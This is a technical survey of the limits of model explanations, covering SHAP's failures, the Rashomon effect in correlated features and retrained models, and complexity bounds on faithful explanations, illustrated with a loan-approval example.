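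The cancellation depends on the input (1, 1), which never occurs in the data but which independent replacement creates. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds again if one also explains such mixed inputs. To do this, one shuffles each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values. In the small model, the shuffled data would include (1, 1), where $x_1$ has a SHAP value of 2. If a feature's average absolute SHAP value over the shuffled data is small, removing the feature makes little difference to the predictions. They prove the same guarantee for KernelSHAP, however poorly it approximates the exact values.

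A data scientist can use this repair to identify which features can be removed, but it doesn't show an applicant which way to change a feature that remains.

### Trained networks

All of these examples were built to make a point, and the theorem is about the worst case. It guarantees that the class contains misleading models, but not that training will produce one, so a bank's real model might never resemble model B.

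Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on trained networks. The tasks were recourse, which means finding out how a change to a feature would affect the outcome, and detecting spurious features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing, so the problem isn't confined to contrived functions.

Plain gradients and LIME did better on tabular data. The theorem doesn't apply to them because neither has additive completeness, and both mainly reflect the model's behaviour near the input, which the tasks tested. They had no advantage on images. A likely reason is that the slope of an image model changes very quickly from one input to the next. Günther and colleagues cite findings that the gradients of ordinary image classifiers are often noisy and hard to interpret, while those of classifiers trained to resist small disturbances often make sense to people.

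*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), a newer experiment, gives slightly more favourable results. It compares attribution scores with the effects of direct interventions inside a language model. The evidence is indirect because the scores are for components of the model's internal activity rather than parts of its input. Most of the associations between scores and measured effects were not significant after statistical correction. Scores for individual cases carried some information about the direction of an effect, but this disappeared when the researchers averaged over cases. When the researchers inserted sentiment, the scores detected it well above chance, but they failed to locate deletions. Agreement among the attribution methods did not indicate whether they agreed with the interventions.

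### Simple models

The fourth premise fails if the model is known to be simple. In a linear model, one can divide a feature's score by its distance from the average to recover the coefficient. The refused applicant's income scored −10 and was 10 below average, so each thousand dollars is worth one point. (This doesn't work for someone whose income is exactly average, since they get a score of zero whatever the coefficient is.)

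Something similar holds for additive models, in which each feature has its own curve and the output is the sum of the curves. Günther and colleagues point out in their work on explanation cards that a plot of a feature's SHAP values in such a model shows how the prediction changes with that feature. For example, the score for the function $x^2 - x$ is −0.6 at $x = 1$ and −0.49 at $x = 1.1$, and the difference of 0.11 is exactly how much the output rises. So a single score can mislead where a series of scores would not. But calculating the second score requires running the model at 1.1, which already shows how the output changes.

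*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* examines how simple a model has to be for explanations of it to be informative, and extends the negative results well beyond complete and linear methods. Suppose a person knows the model's class, for example decision trees, and its output for one input. Many trees fit that description. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down what those trees could output on a random sample of other inputs. An explanation that excludes a few trees without restricting the possible outputs on any sample isn't informative.

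| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions, even with a limit on the slope | functions with a limit on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP with independent replacement | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, some input with a different outcome | trees of any depth, continuous functions | trees of limited depth |
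| Counterfactual, the nearest such input | | all the classes in the row above |

The last row is an exception because anyone who knows the nearest input with a different outcome also knows that every closer input has the same outcome as the original. But practical software searches for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest.

The SHAP result holds because SHAP values at $x$ depend only on the overall average and the outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with $x$. A tree that can grow without limit can put each of a thousand other applicants in a separate leaf, small enough to avoid those inputs, and adjust outputs elsewhere to keep the average the same. The result holds even for additive models if their curves can be trees of any depth. For the classes in the middle column, any finite number of explanations remains uninformative.

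That last claim is in a sense too strong, because "informative" here means that a person can exclude some behaviour with certainty, and nobody expects a trained tree to have a tiny leaf around every applicant who asks for an explanation. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from high probability to future research, and accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful hints for debugging or exploring data. Their results do show that a conclusion about changed inputs needs an assumption about the model as well as the explanation. If a bank tells an applicant the slope but not how quickly it can change, the applicant has to make that assumption without knowing whether it's true.

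With the assumption stated, the slope becomes quite useful. If the slope at $x$ is $s$ and it changes by at most $\beta$ per unit, then for an increase of $h$

$$f(x+h)-f(x)\ \ge\ sh-\tfrac{\beta}{2}h^2$$

For $x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, $s$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 2, so the output is certain to rise for any increase in $x$ smaller than 1. The SHAP value of −0.6 provides no such bound.

### Running the model again

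Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then querying the model, which can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. If the applicant wants to know whether a 5,000-dollar raise would be enough, the bank can enter 45 instead of 40. The formula gives 45 − 30 + 6 = 21, which is still below 30. This takes one extra run of the model and doesn't require a reference, a rule for absent features or a theorem.

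The cost rises when the question covers many possible changes at once. Suppose someone asks whether any combination of changes to ten features would get the loan approved, and that the successful combinations occupy 40% of the range of each feature. A random query succeeds with probability $p = 0.4^{10}$, or about one in 10,000. The chance that at least one of $n$ queries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

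This comes to about 88% after 20,000 queries and reaches 90% at about 22,000. Reaching 90% would take 224 queries with five features and more than 200 million with twenty. A more efficient search can need far fewer queries on a well-behaved model, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove an exponential lower bound on the number needed in the worst case.

A single successful query proves that a route to approval exists, but if every query fails, a route may still exist between the inputs the bank tried. Ruling it out also requires an assumption about how fast the output can change.

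Even testing a language model's internal components separately can take too much compute. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka attribution* that testing each component takes one run of the model, and testing all combinations of $n$ components takes $2^n$ runs. They instead learn the scores by training on the task itself. At each step, they pick a random number $k$, keep roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components unchanged, and push the rest towards the values they would have on a contrasting input. They then adjust the scores to preserve the model's original behaviour as well as possible. On a public benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, their method averages 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

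Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to their method. One reason is that only the order of the scores matters, so they needn't add up to a particular total. The stronger reason is that the method optimises the task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues had asked for. Their argument seems right, but avoiding the theorem's premises doesn't guarantee that the method works. It is trained to find which components are enough to preserve a behaviour, and someone with a different question would need to define a different loss and train again.

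Even when direct querying is easy, it doesn't show how changing one input would affect the others, because the person who enters the new values decides what else stays the same. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) points out that recourse advice without causal knowledge treats every feature as independently changeable. If only the income changes, the bank's formula approves the applicant at 54. But the applicant pays 12,000 dollars a year towards debts, which would be a smaller share of income after a raise. At an income of 49, the debt ratio would be about 24.5 and the score 49 − 24.5 + 6 = 30.5, so 49 is enough. If the extra money comes from a new job and the years of employment restart at zero, the applicant needs about 53. The formula gives the right output for each of these sets of inputs, but it contains no information about which set a raise would produce.

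A change can also alter the model's output without altering the outcome the model is meant to predict. Avasarala and Gupta (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of people opening dummy credit card accounts, which raises their credit score but not their ability to repay. If enough people follow advice to do this, the model becomes less accurate, the lender retrains it and the advice stops working. In their analysis, recommendations that ignore causal structure can cause large responses of this kind, while those that account for it reduce the effect of gaming.

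## Correlated inputs and equally accurate models

When a lender retrains its model, the new model can be as accurate as the old one but rely on different features. This happens easily when two features carry nearly the same information.

Suppose the outcome is $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$, where $x_1$ and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1. A second feature, $x_2$, equals $x_1$ plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Model A outputs $x_1$ and model B outputs $x_2$. Their mean squared errors are 1 and 1.0001, a gap that would reach two standard errors only with about 160,000 test cases. If $y$ depended equally on both features, the two errors would be identical and no accuracy test of any size could distinguish the models.

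Suppose both features average 0. For a case with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, independent replacement gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 1 and 0 in model A, and 0 and 1 in model B. A third model, $5x_1 - 4x_2$, is nearly as accurate (its error is 1.0016), but its scores are 5 and −4. So the score for $x_2$ can be positive, negative or zero in three models that make almost the same predictions.

Opacity doesn't cause this problem, since anyone can read these three formulas, and ordinary linear regression has it too. If two standardised features have correlation $\rho$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between their fitted coefficients has variance $2\sigma^2/(n(1-\rho))$ across samples of $n$ cases. Suppose both true coefficients are 0.5, $\sigma$ is 1 and there are 1,000 cases. With uncorrelated features, the fitted coefficients typically differ by about 0.045. At $\rho = 0.99$ they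 typically differ by about 0.45, so one sample might give 0.73 and 0.27 and the next the reverse.

The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) recounts that Breiman illustrated the effect with feature scores that varied from model to model. The set of models that perform about as well as the best one is called the Rashomon set.

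### One ranking for every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful: whenever one feature has a higher attribution than another in a model, it ranks higher.
- It is stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is decisive: for any two features, it puts one above the other.

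They call the last property completeness, but it is unrelated to additive completeness. The theorem's only premise is the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, training could produce one model in which the first has the higher attribution and another in which the second does.

The proof is by contradiction. A decisive ranking has to put either $x_1$ or $x_2$ on top. If it puts $x_1$ on top, stability means that $x_1$ is also on top for model B. But $x_2$ has the higher attribution in model B, so a faithful ranking has to put $x_2$ on top. If the ranking puts $x_2$ on top instead, faithfulness fails for model A, where $x_1$ has the higher attribution.

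In an appendix, Caraker and colleagues concede that this part is close to trivial, since one fixed ranking can't match models that disagree. The result therefore depends on the premise that models do disagree, which they support with a symmetry argument. If exchanging two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, exchanging their roles in a good model gives an equally good model with the attributions swapped. A training algorithm with no built-in preference will therefore produce each ranking of the two features half the time.

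Real features are rarely that symmetric, and correlation alone isn't enough to make their order of importance unstable. In loan data from Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributes about three times as much to the predictions, and Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs. In a breast cancer dataset, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance. Their order flipped at a rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected if the order were random. For "mean area" and "mean concave points", which have a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, the rate was 2%.

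Rankings are unstable only if something also varies between training runs. XGBoost, a popular program for gradient boosting, gave identical rankings for 50 random seeds when every tree used all the rows and columns of the data. Training it on different subsets of the records made the rankings unstable again.

Conditioning also credits a feature for what it reveals about the others, which brings the scores from models A and B closer together but doesn't make them equal. If the two features follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, the scores become 0.55 and 0.45 in model A, and 0.45 and 0.55 in model B, so the models still rank the features in opposite orders.

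### How far one feature can pull ahead

Gradient boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, fitting each to the errors that the earlier ones left. If the first tree happens to split on $x_1$, it removes part of the signal that the two features share, and $x_2$ has less to add from then on. Caraker and colleagues derive a formula for the resulting imbalance:

$$\frac{\text{attribution of the feature that went first}}{\text{attribution of the other}}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

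The part of $x_2$ that $x_1$ doesn't predict has a variance of $1-\rho^2$. If later splits divide between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the proportion 1 to $1-\rho^2$, the proportion at $\rho = 0.8$ is 1 to 0.36, so about 74 out of 100 splits use $x_1$ and 26 use $x_2$. If each feature's attribution is also proportional to its number of splits, the attribution of $x_1$ is about 2.8 times that of $x_2$.

The derivation further requires each split to capture all of the signal in its feature. Real trees don't do this, and the ratios of split counts that Caraker and colleagues measured in XGBoost models are mostly much smaller at high correlations:

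| Correlation | Formula | Trees with one split | Trees of depth 3 | Trees of depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

A single split through the middle of a normally distributed feature captures $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of its variance. Accounting for this partial capture changes the ratio to $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$. With the fitted $\alpha = 0.60$ for one-split trees, the ratio at $\rho = 0.8$ is 1.6 rather than 2.8. The original formula is best read as an upper-end estimate for strongly correlated features, not as a prediction for a real model.

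*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) provides better evidence for the mechanism itself. It compared one model of about 15,000 trees with an average over separately trained models that had about as many trees in total. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the feature rankings from repeated runs had an average rank correlation of 0.938 for the single large model, 0.958 for an ordinary tuned model and 0.977 for the averaged models. Making a single model bigger therefore made its explanation less repeatable.

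Caraker and colleagues checked 305 theorems and lemmas in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The core impossibility depends only on the Rashomon property. For the boosting ratio, they assumed the split counts and the proportionality as axioms. Lean therefore verified that the ratio follows from these axioms, but not that boosting produces those counts. The table shows that it often doesn't. The work also exposed two contradictions in the original axioms. One axiom had implied that in any collection of models, every feature in a group goes first equally often, which is false for a collection of identical models.

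### How often rankings change

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 and called a pair unstable if the less common order of its two features appeared in more than 10% of the models. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair was unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

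They describe 68% as a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will miss many pairs that are truly just above the threshold. But the true share could also be lower than 68%. By their own calculation, a pair whose less common order has a true rate of 5% will still look unstable 7.5% of the time, and one such pair is enough for the whole dataset to count towards the 68%. A dataset with ten of these pairs would have about a 54% chance of being counted, if the pairs behaved independently. The figure also doesn't mean that most of the ranking changes in those datasets.

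The effect also occurs in neural networks. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks, varying only one source of randomness in each group: the initial weights, the order of the training data or the dropout pattern (which units training switches off at random). They then compared which features scored highest in pairs of similarly accurate networks that predicted the same class for the same input. On three tabular datasets, varying the initial weights generally led to the least overlap. On images, the three sources differed less. A larger Rashomon set didn't necessarily mean more disagreement, so the number of good models is a poor estimate of how much their explanations differ.

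The networks also differed in their predictions. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the average accuracy was about 86%, but for up to half of the test images at least two networks in the Rashomon set gave different labels. Accuracy is an average over many cases, so one model might reject a loan applicant whom an equally accurate model would approve.

### Averaging over retrained models

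The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to give up decisiveness and allow ties. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Train about 25 models on the same data with different random seeds.
2. For each model, calculate every feature's average absolute SHAP value over a set of cases.
3. Average these values over the models.
4. For each pair of features, divide the average difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the difference across models divided by $\sqrt{25}$.
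5. If the result is below 1.96, report a tie. Otherwise rank the feature with the higher average first.

Suppose income scores 0.02 higher than debt ratio on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 across the 25 models. The standard error is 0.03. Dividing the average difference by the standard error gives 0.67, so the two features tie. If the average difference were 0.20, the ratio would be 6.7 and income would rank first.

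A more elaborate version, called DASH, trains 200 models with randomly chosen settings and lets each tree see only 10% to 50% of the features. It discards models that predict noticeably worse than the best, keeps up to 30 that differ most in the features they use, and averages their SHAP values. In their paper on first-mover bias, Caraker and colleagues measured how well the rankings from repeated runs agreed, with 1 meaning the same ranking every time:

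| Data | Best single model | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Simulated, nonlinear, correlation 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |

Most of the gain comes from averaging over independently trained models, and changing the seed is often enough. But 25 models may be too few. Getting the order of two features right 95% of the time takes about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ here is the true average difference between the features and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. For worst perimeter and worst area, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, so about 120 models are needed. With 25, the flip rate was still 30%. Caraker and colleagues report no flips with 50, but they had trained only 50 models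 for this test, so there was only one possible average and the order could not flip.

A tie therefore means only that too few models were trained to separate the two features, which may still differ in importance. Training more models could break the tie.

A bigger concern is that averaging the scores of models A and B gives each feature 0.5, which is true of neither model. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their solution changes what is being explained, from one model to a consensus. A bank could remove the mismatch by also averaging the models' predictions and using that average to make its decisions. Because Shapley values are linear, the averaged scores for each applicant (with their signs kept) would then be faithful to the system in use, but the bank would have to run 25 models for every decision. Caraker and colleagues cite contrary advice from Paillard and colleagues to explain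 one large ensemble rather than average several explanations, and report that this didn't fix the instability. But the ensemble they tested was a single boosted model whose trees depend on one another, so the result isn't evidence against deploying an average of independent models.

Other researchers report how much a feature's importance varies instead of averaging it. In 2019, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed giving the range of a feature's importance over all good models. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) lists later work that plots the importances as a cloud of points or estimates their distribution. That paper also considers relevant factors missing from the data. According to *VAR* (2025), it has recently become possible to list the whole Rashomon set for decision trees and additive models. Researchers can only sample it for neural networks.

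The range of coefficients across nearly equally accurate models can be much more informative than the fact that the models tie. In the example with $x_1$ and its near copy, among all linear models whose error is within 1% of the best, the coefficient of $x_1$ can be anything from about −9 to 11, but the sum of the two coefficients has to stay between 0.9 and 1.1. The data determine the joint contribution quite precisely but give almost no information about how to divide it. This supports another suggestion from Caraker and colleagues, to report one total for a correlated group and warn readers not to rank its members. When people average attributions, Apicella and colleagues recommend also showing the spread, for example how often each feature was among the highest-scoring ones.

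### Which model the question is about

The attributions of a single model are still definite. If a bank deploys model A, $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0, given a reference and a rule for absent features. Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed procedure with a fixed seed produces a reproducible ranking. Their theorem limits explanations that are supposed to hold for every model the procedure could have produced, or for the world the data came from.

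The SHAP scores of one fixed model can also change between runs, because the software estimates them from random samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) finds such changes even for confident predictions. Larger samples reduce this variation. When Caraker and colleagues explained one neural network 20 times, 11% of feature pairs were unstable with 50 background cases per run, and 4% with 200. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% were unstable, and more sampling can't remove that instability.

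The distinction weakens their claim that an audit for proxy discrimination is a coin flip. They imagine two auditors who train the same kind of model on the same data with different seeds, then disagree about whether it relies on a stand-in for race. But these auditors have examined different models. Two auditors who examine the deployed model with the same method and reference should agree, apart from sampling error. If the finding changes after the bank retrains, the new model may actually rely on different features.

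Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features, including salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 applicants refused, the main reason depended on which of 25 models was explained. They recommend giving applicants reasons averaged across models, which were the same every time. But whatever the law requires of such notices, an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused them, or what would get them approved now, needs an explanation of the deployed model, and a stable average is a poor substitute. Suppose the deployed model uses salary and ignores bonuses, while other equally accurate models do the reverse. An averaged explanation would present the two as equally important, and the applicant could negotiate a larger bonus without improving their chances.

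The same applicant needs the wider kind of explanation if they plan to reapply next year, after the bank has retrained its model, or to try another lender. They also need it to argue that the refusal was arbitrary. If 24 out of 25 equally accurate models would have approved the loan, that strongly supports their case, but they couldn't learn it from an explanation of the deployed model alone.

The choice between models A and B matters to engineers once the two features stop being correlated. If a fault sets $x_2$ to zero, model A is unaffected while model B's mean squared error doubles, from 1 to 2. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) found something similar in systems that choose a series of actions. Several behaved identically but had different attributions, and their behaviour diverged once conditions changed. An averaged explanation would hide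 the dependence that the engineer needs to find.

A medical researcher who wants to know which of two correlated measurements affects a disease can't learn this from predictive models alone. The deployed model may rely on one rather than the other by chance, and averaging over a thousand retrained models would at best show which one predicts slightly better. The researcher needs an experiment that changes one without the other, or causal assumptions that make it possible to separate their effects.

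## How long and how costly a faithful explanation must be

Models A and B fit on one line each, so a complete and faithful explanation of either takes a few seconds to read. A large language model's code and full list of parameters are also a complete explanation of it, and Suzuki and Wang estimate how long a person would need to read them. At a typical 238 words a minute, someone who never slept would read about 4 billion bits a year. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, takes up 28 billion bits even at 4 bits per parameter. Reading it would take about seven years and would not tell the reader how the model works.

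A cleverer author might write a shorter explanation that is just as complete. Two recent papers use the theory of computation to examine how much shorter it could be.

### The shortest complete description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function $f$, written $K(f)$, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that returns $f(x)$ for every input $x$. The same idea applies to strings. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because one line of code prints them all. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself. Switching to another programming language changes $K$ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. No algorithm can compute $K$ in general. Finding a short program shows that $K$ is small, but a failed search does not rule out that a short program exists.

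In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function $g$ that stands in for the model $f$, and proves that an error-free explanation needs at least $K(f)$ bits, the length of the shortest program that computes $f$. If $g$ matches $f$ on every input, then any program for $g$ is also a program for $f$, so it can't be shorter than $K(f)$. A significantly shorter explanation must therefore get at least one input wrong.

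It may not matter much if an explanation is wrong about one input. Suppose a bank with a million customers uses the loan formula but always refuses 1,000 of them, whose account numbers follow no pattern. Listing them takes about 11,400 bits, and a perfect explanation has to include the list. But the formula alone matches the bank's decision for at least 99.9% of customers, and an explanation can add "except for some people on a list" so that readers know there are exceptions.

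The error is larger for a model with no pattern. With 20 yes/no features there are about a million possible inputs, and a model that answers each one as if by coin toss takes about a million bits to explain fully. The counting argument in Rao's proof shows that an explanation up to about 18% of that length, here around 189,000 bits, is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the full length, but this is too strong, because explanations somewhat longer than 189,000 bits can do better. A trained model that resembled coin tosses couldn't predict new cases, so banks have no reason to use one.

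A bigger problem is that a short description may be unreadable. For example, a few lines of code can reproduce a network whose billion parameters were all set by a random number generator seeded with 7. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore tiny, but a reader can't learn from those lines how it will treat a particular input. Rao counts every function with a short enough program as interpretable, which would include this network. Similarly, the training code, random seed and training data together determine a trained model's parameters (if the hardware behaves identically each time). For a network that learned a game by playing against itself, the code and seed are enough. So a huge model can have a complete description far shorter than its list of parameters, even though people still can't read the model.

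### Trading explanation length against performance

Suzuki and Wang avoid this problem by treating shortness only as necessary for readability. If no short explanation exists, no readable one does either. Their theorem, which lies behind the four incompatible conditions described earlier, is an inequality about averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 Q(Y\mid X)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(X)\big]+\text{small terms}\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[C(Y\mid X)\big]$$

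Here $X$ is an input and $Y$ is the output that the environment pairs with it, such as a good answer to a question. $Q(Y\mid X)$ is the probability the model gives $Y$. Its negative logarithm, the log perplexity, is low for a good model. $\ell(X)$ is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of what the model does with $X$. A fixed program can calculate the model's probability for every possible output from such an explanation. $C(Y\mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $Y$ when given $X$. The small terms are a constant and twice the logarithm of the explanation's length.

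The inequality holds because adding a codeword to a faithful explanation gives enough information to print the output. Suppose the model gives four possible outputs the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Anyone who knows these probabilities can assign the outputs the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, whose lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits are exactly the negative logarithms of the probabilities. The explanation supplies the probabilities, and a fixed decoder uses them to turn the codeword into $Y$. The explanation, codeword and decoder together form a program that prints $Y$ from $X$, so their total length can't be less than $C(Y\mid X)$. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the codeword begins.

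Two artificial environments show when an explanation must be long. In one, the correct output is always the same record of 10,000 past coin tosses. A good model gives that record a probability near 1, so its log perplexity is near zero and its explanation needs about 10,000 bits. In the other, someone tosses a coin 10,000 more times for each input. The outputs are just as complex, but even the best model can only give every sequence the same tiny probability. Its log perplexity is 10,000 bits, and "the tosses are fair and independent" explains the model completely. An explanation therefore has to be long only if the model successfully predicts outputs that are complex for some reason other than chance.

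The inequality is almost uninformative for a single loan decision. "Print yes" and "print no" are both short programs, so $C(Y\mid X)$ is at most a small constant, and the constant among the small terms can absorb it.

Even for a long output, the inequality never requires an explanation of that one output to be much longer than the output itself, because "Print the following text" is a program for any output. Anyone who can read a 500-word answer could read an explanation of that length. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, that answer is a completely faithful explanation under Suzuki and Wang's definition, because it determines the probability of every possible output, even though someone who asked why the model gave it would learn nothing from it.

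The inequality is more useful for many decisions taken together. We can treat a million loan applications as one input and the million correct answers as one output. If the answers follow no pattern in the applications, their complexity is about a million bits. A model that gives each correct answer a probability of 0.9 has a log perplexity of 0.152 bits per answer, or 152,000 bits in total, so its explanation has to supply roughly the other 848,000 bits. Such a model must have memorised the answers. If instead a formula as short as the bank's produces the correct answers, their complexity is only a few hundred bits, and the inequality no longer sets a minimum length for the explanation.

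Real repayment data lie somewhere between these cases, and nobody can calculate where, because the complexity isn't computable. Suzuki and Wang accept this. They infer that language is complex because nobody got a computer to write well until models became very large, so there is probably no short program that does it. This is a reasonable guess about language, but it gives a bank no reason to think that lending is equally complex.

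### Shorter explanations of smaller regions

An explanation can also be shorter if it covers fewer inputs. Rao proves that, for a given length, the best explanation of a model near one input is on average at least as accurate as the best explanation of the whole model. This is because an explanation of the whole model can also be used near any one input.

Allowing a margin of error can make an explanation much shorter when the function is smooth. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, every input closer than $\delta/L$ to the original has an output within $\delta$ of the original output. In the loan formula, $L$ is about 2.45 points, so "the score is 16, give or take 5" is true of everyone within about two units of the refused applicant. This statement takes only a few bits, but it covers very few people and doesn't mention any feature.

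Rao claims that the length of a faithful explanation grows only logarithmically as the region gets wider. The proof divides the region into small cells and uses one constant in each, but leaves out the space needed to store the constants. With ten features and a region ten times as wide, there could be on the order of ten billion cells. A linear function can be described with one slope per feature instead of all these constants, but an irregular function might need billions of separate values. So local explanations can be much simpler, provided the region is small or the model behaves regularly inside it.

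The upper bound on an explanation's length can be much smaller if the explanation only has to be accurate on inputs that actually occur. In Rao's example, data with 1,000 features lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, so the bound grows like $(1/\delta)^{10}$ rather than $(1/\delta)^{1000}$, where $\delta$ is the tolerated error. Ten dimensions can still be too many, since $(1/\delta)^{10}$ is ten billion at $\delta = 0.1$. An explanation that is accurate only on such a surface may also be wrong about the altered inputs in many counterfactual questions.

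### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it can take too long. Computer scientists have studied this problem mostly for two kinds of explanation, sufficient reasons and contrastive reasons. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines a sufficient reason as a set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. It defines a contrastive reason as a set of features that can reverse the decision if their values change while the others stay the same. The smallest contrastive reason corresponds to a counterfactual explanation that changes as few features as possible.

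Contrastive and sufficient reasons both depend on which values are possible. Suppose the bank's form accepts incomes from 20 to 60, debt ratios from 10 to 50 and between 0 and 8 years of employment. The refused applicant (income 40, debt ratio 30, 3 years) is 14 points short of approval. The best possible income would add 20 points, the best debt ratio 20 and the longest employment 10. Income and debt ratio are therefore each a contrastive reason, because changing either one alone could reverse the refusal. Together they are a sufficient reason, because no length of employment that the form accepts could make up the 14 points. Neither is sufficient alone, because a change in the other could still lead to approval.

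For a linear formula with any number of features, we can find the smallest sufficient reason by sorting the features by how many points each could add. We then release them from the smallest upwards for as long as the total for the released features stays below the gap. The remaining features form the smallest sufficient reason.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is much harder for other models. A decision tree tests features in sequence and reaches a decision at the end of a branch, so the features along that branch are always a sufficient reason. The branch may include features that don't matter, though. For example, a tree might test the postcode first and then apply the same income test whatever the postcode is. Dropping unnecessary features one at a time may not lead to the smallest set. Suppose a fraud check holds a payment if flag 1 is on or if flags 2 and 3 are both on, and a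 payment has all three on. Dropping flag 1 first leaves flags 2 and 3, even though flag 1 alone would have been enough.

Barceló and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree is NP-hard. A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, which is an open question, no polynomial-time method solves every case of an NP-hard problem. But NP-hardness doesn't imply that the running time has to grow exponentially, or that a particular bank's tree is a hard case.

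For neural networks the problem is harder still, since even checking one proposed set means ruling out every possible combination of the other features. The table lists results that Bassan and colleagues prove or cite:

| What to find | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient reason for one decision | NP-hard | harder class than NP |
| Smallest contrastive reason for one decision | polynomial time | NP-hard |
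| For one decision, a set that is sufficient with a chosen probability and has no unnecessary features | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| The same, with the probability averaged over all inputs | polynomial time if the features are independent | polynomial time on a finite dataset |

The third task is harder, even though it demands less than certainty, because adding a true fact can lower the probability. Suppose a model releases every payment except those from a new device without a security code, and the four combinations of device and code are equally common. Take a payment from a new device with a code, which the model released. The chance of release is 75% if we know nothing about the payment, but falls to 50% once we know that the device is new. A method that adds or removes one feature at a time can therefore get stuck.

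Bassan and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the probability is averaged over all inputs. In the same example, two random payments get the same decision 62.5% of the time with no features fixed, and 75% of the time if they must match on whether the device is new. Because fixing more features never lowers the averaged probability, removing features one by one always ends with a set that contains no unnecessary ones.

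An auditor can thus efficiently find out which features a model generally needs, even for a neural network, although the guarantee holds only for the dataset. The refused applicant, who asks about one decision, may not be able to get an answer efficiently. The applicant can't rely on the average result either, because features that are usually enough may not be enough in their case.

### The cost of exact Shapley values

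The Shapley formula adds up terms for every subset of the features, but some models allow shortcuts. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) identifies where these exist. In the table, "hard" means NP-hard or in a similar class, such as #P-hard, which covers problems of counting solutions rather than finding one.

| Model | One fixed reference | Independent replacement | Conditioning |
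|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, single decision trees, tree ensembles that add up scores | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time if the features are independent, otherwise hard |
| Tree ensembles that vote on a class | hard | hard | hard |
| Neural networks | hard | hard | hard |

The first two rows differ because Shapley values are linear, so a sum of trees can be explained one tree at a time, but a majority vote isn't a sum. A lender with a boosted tree model can therefore compute exact Shapley values efficiently for an applicant's score, but a lender whose trees vote may have no efficient way to compute them for the decision.

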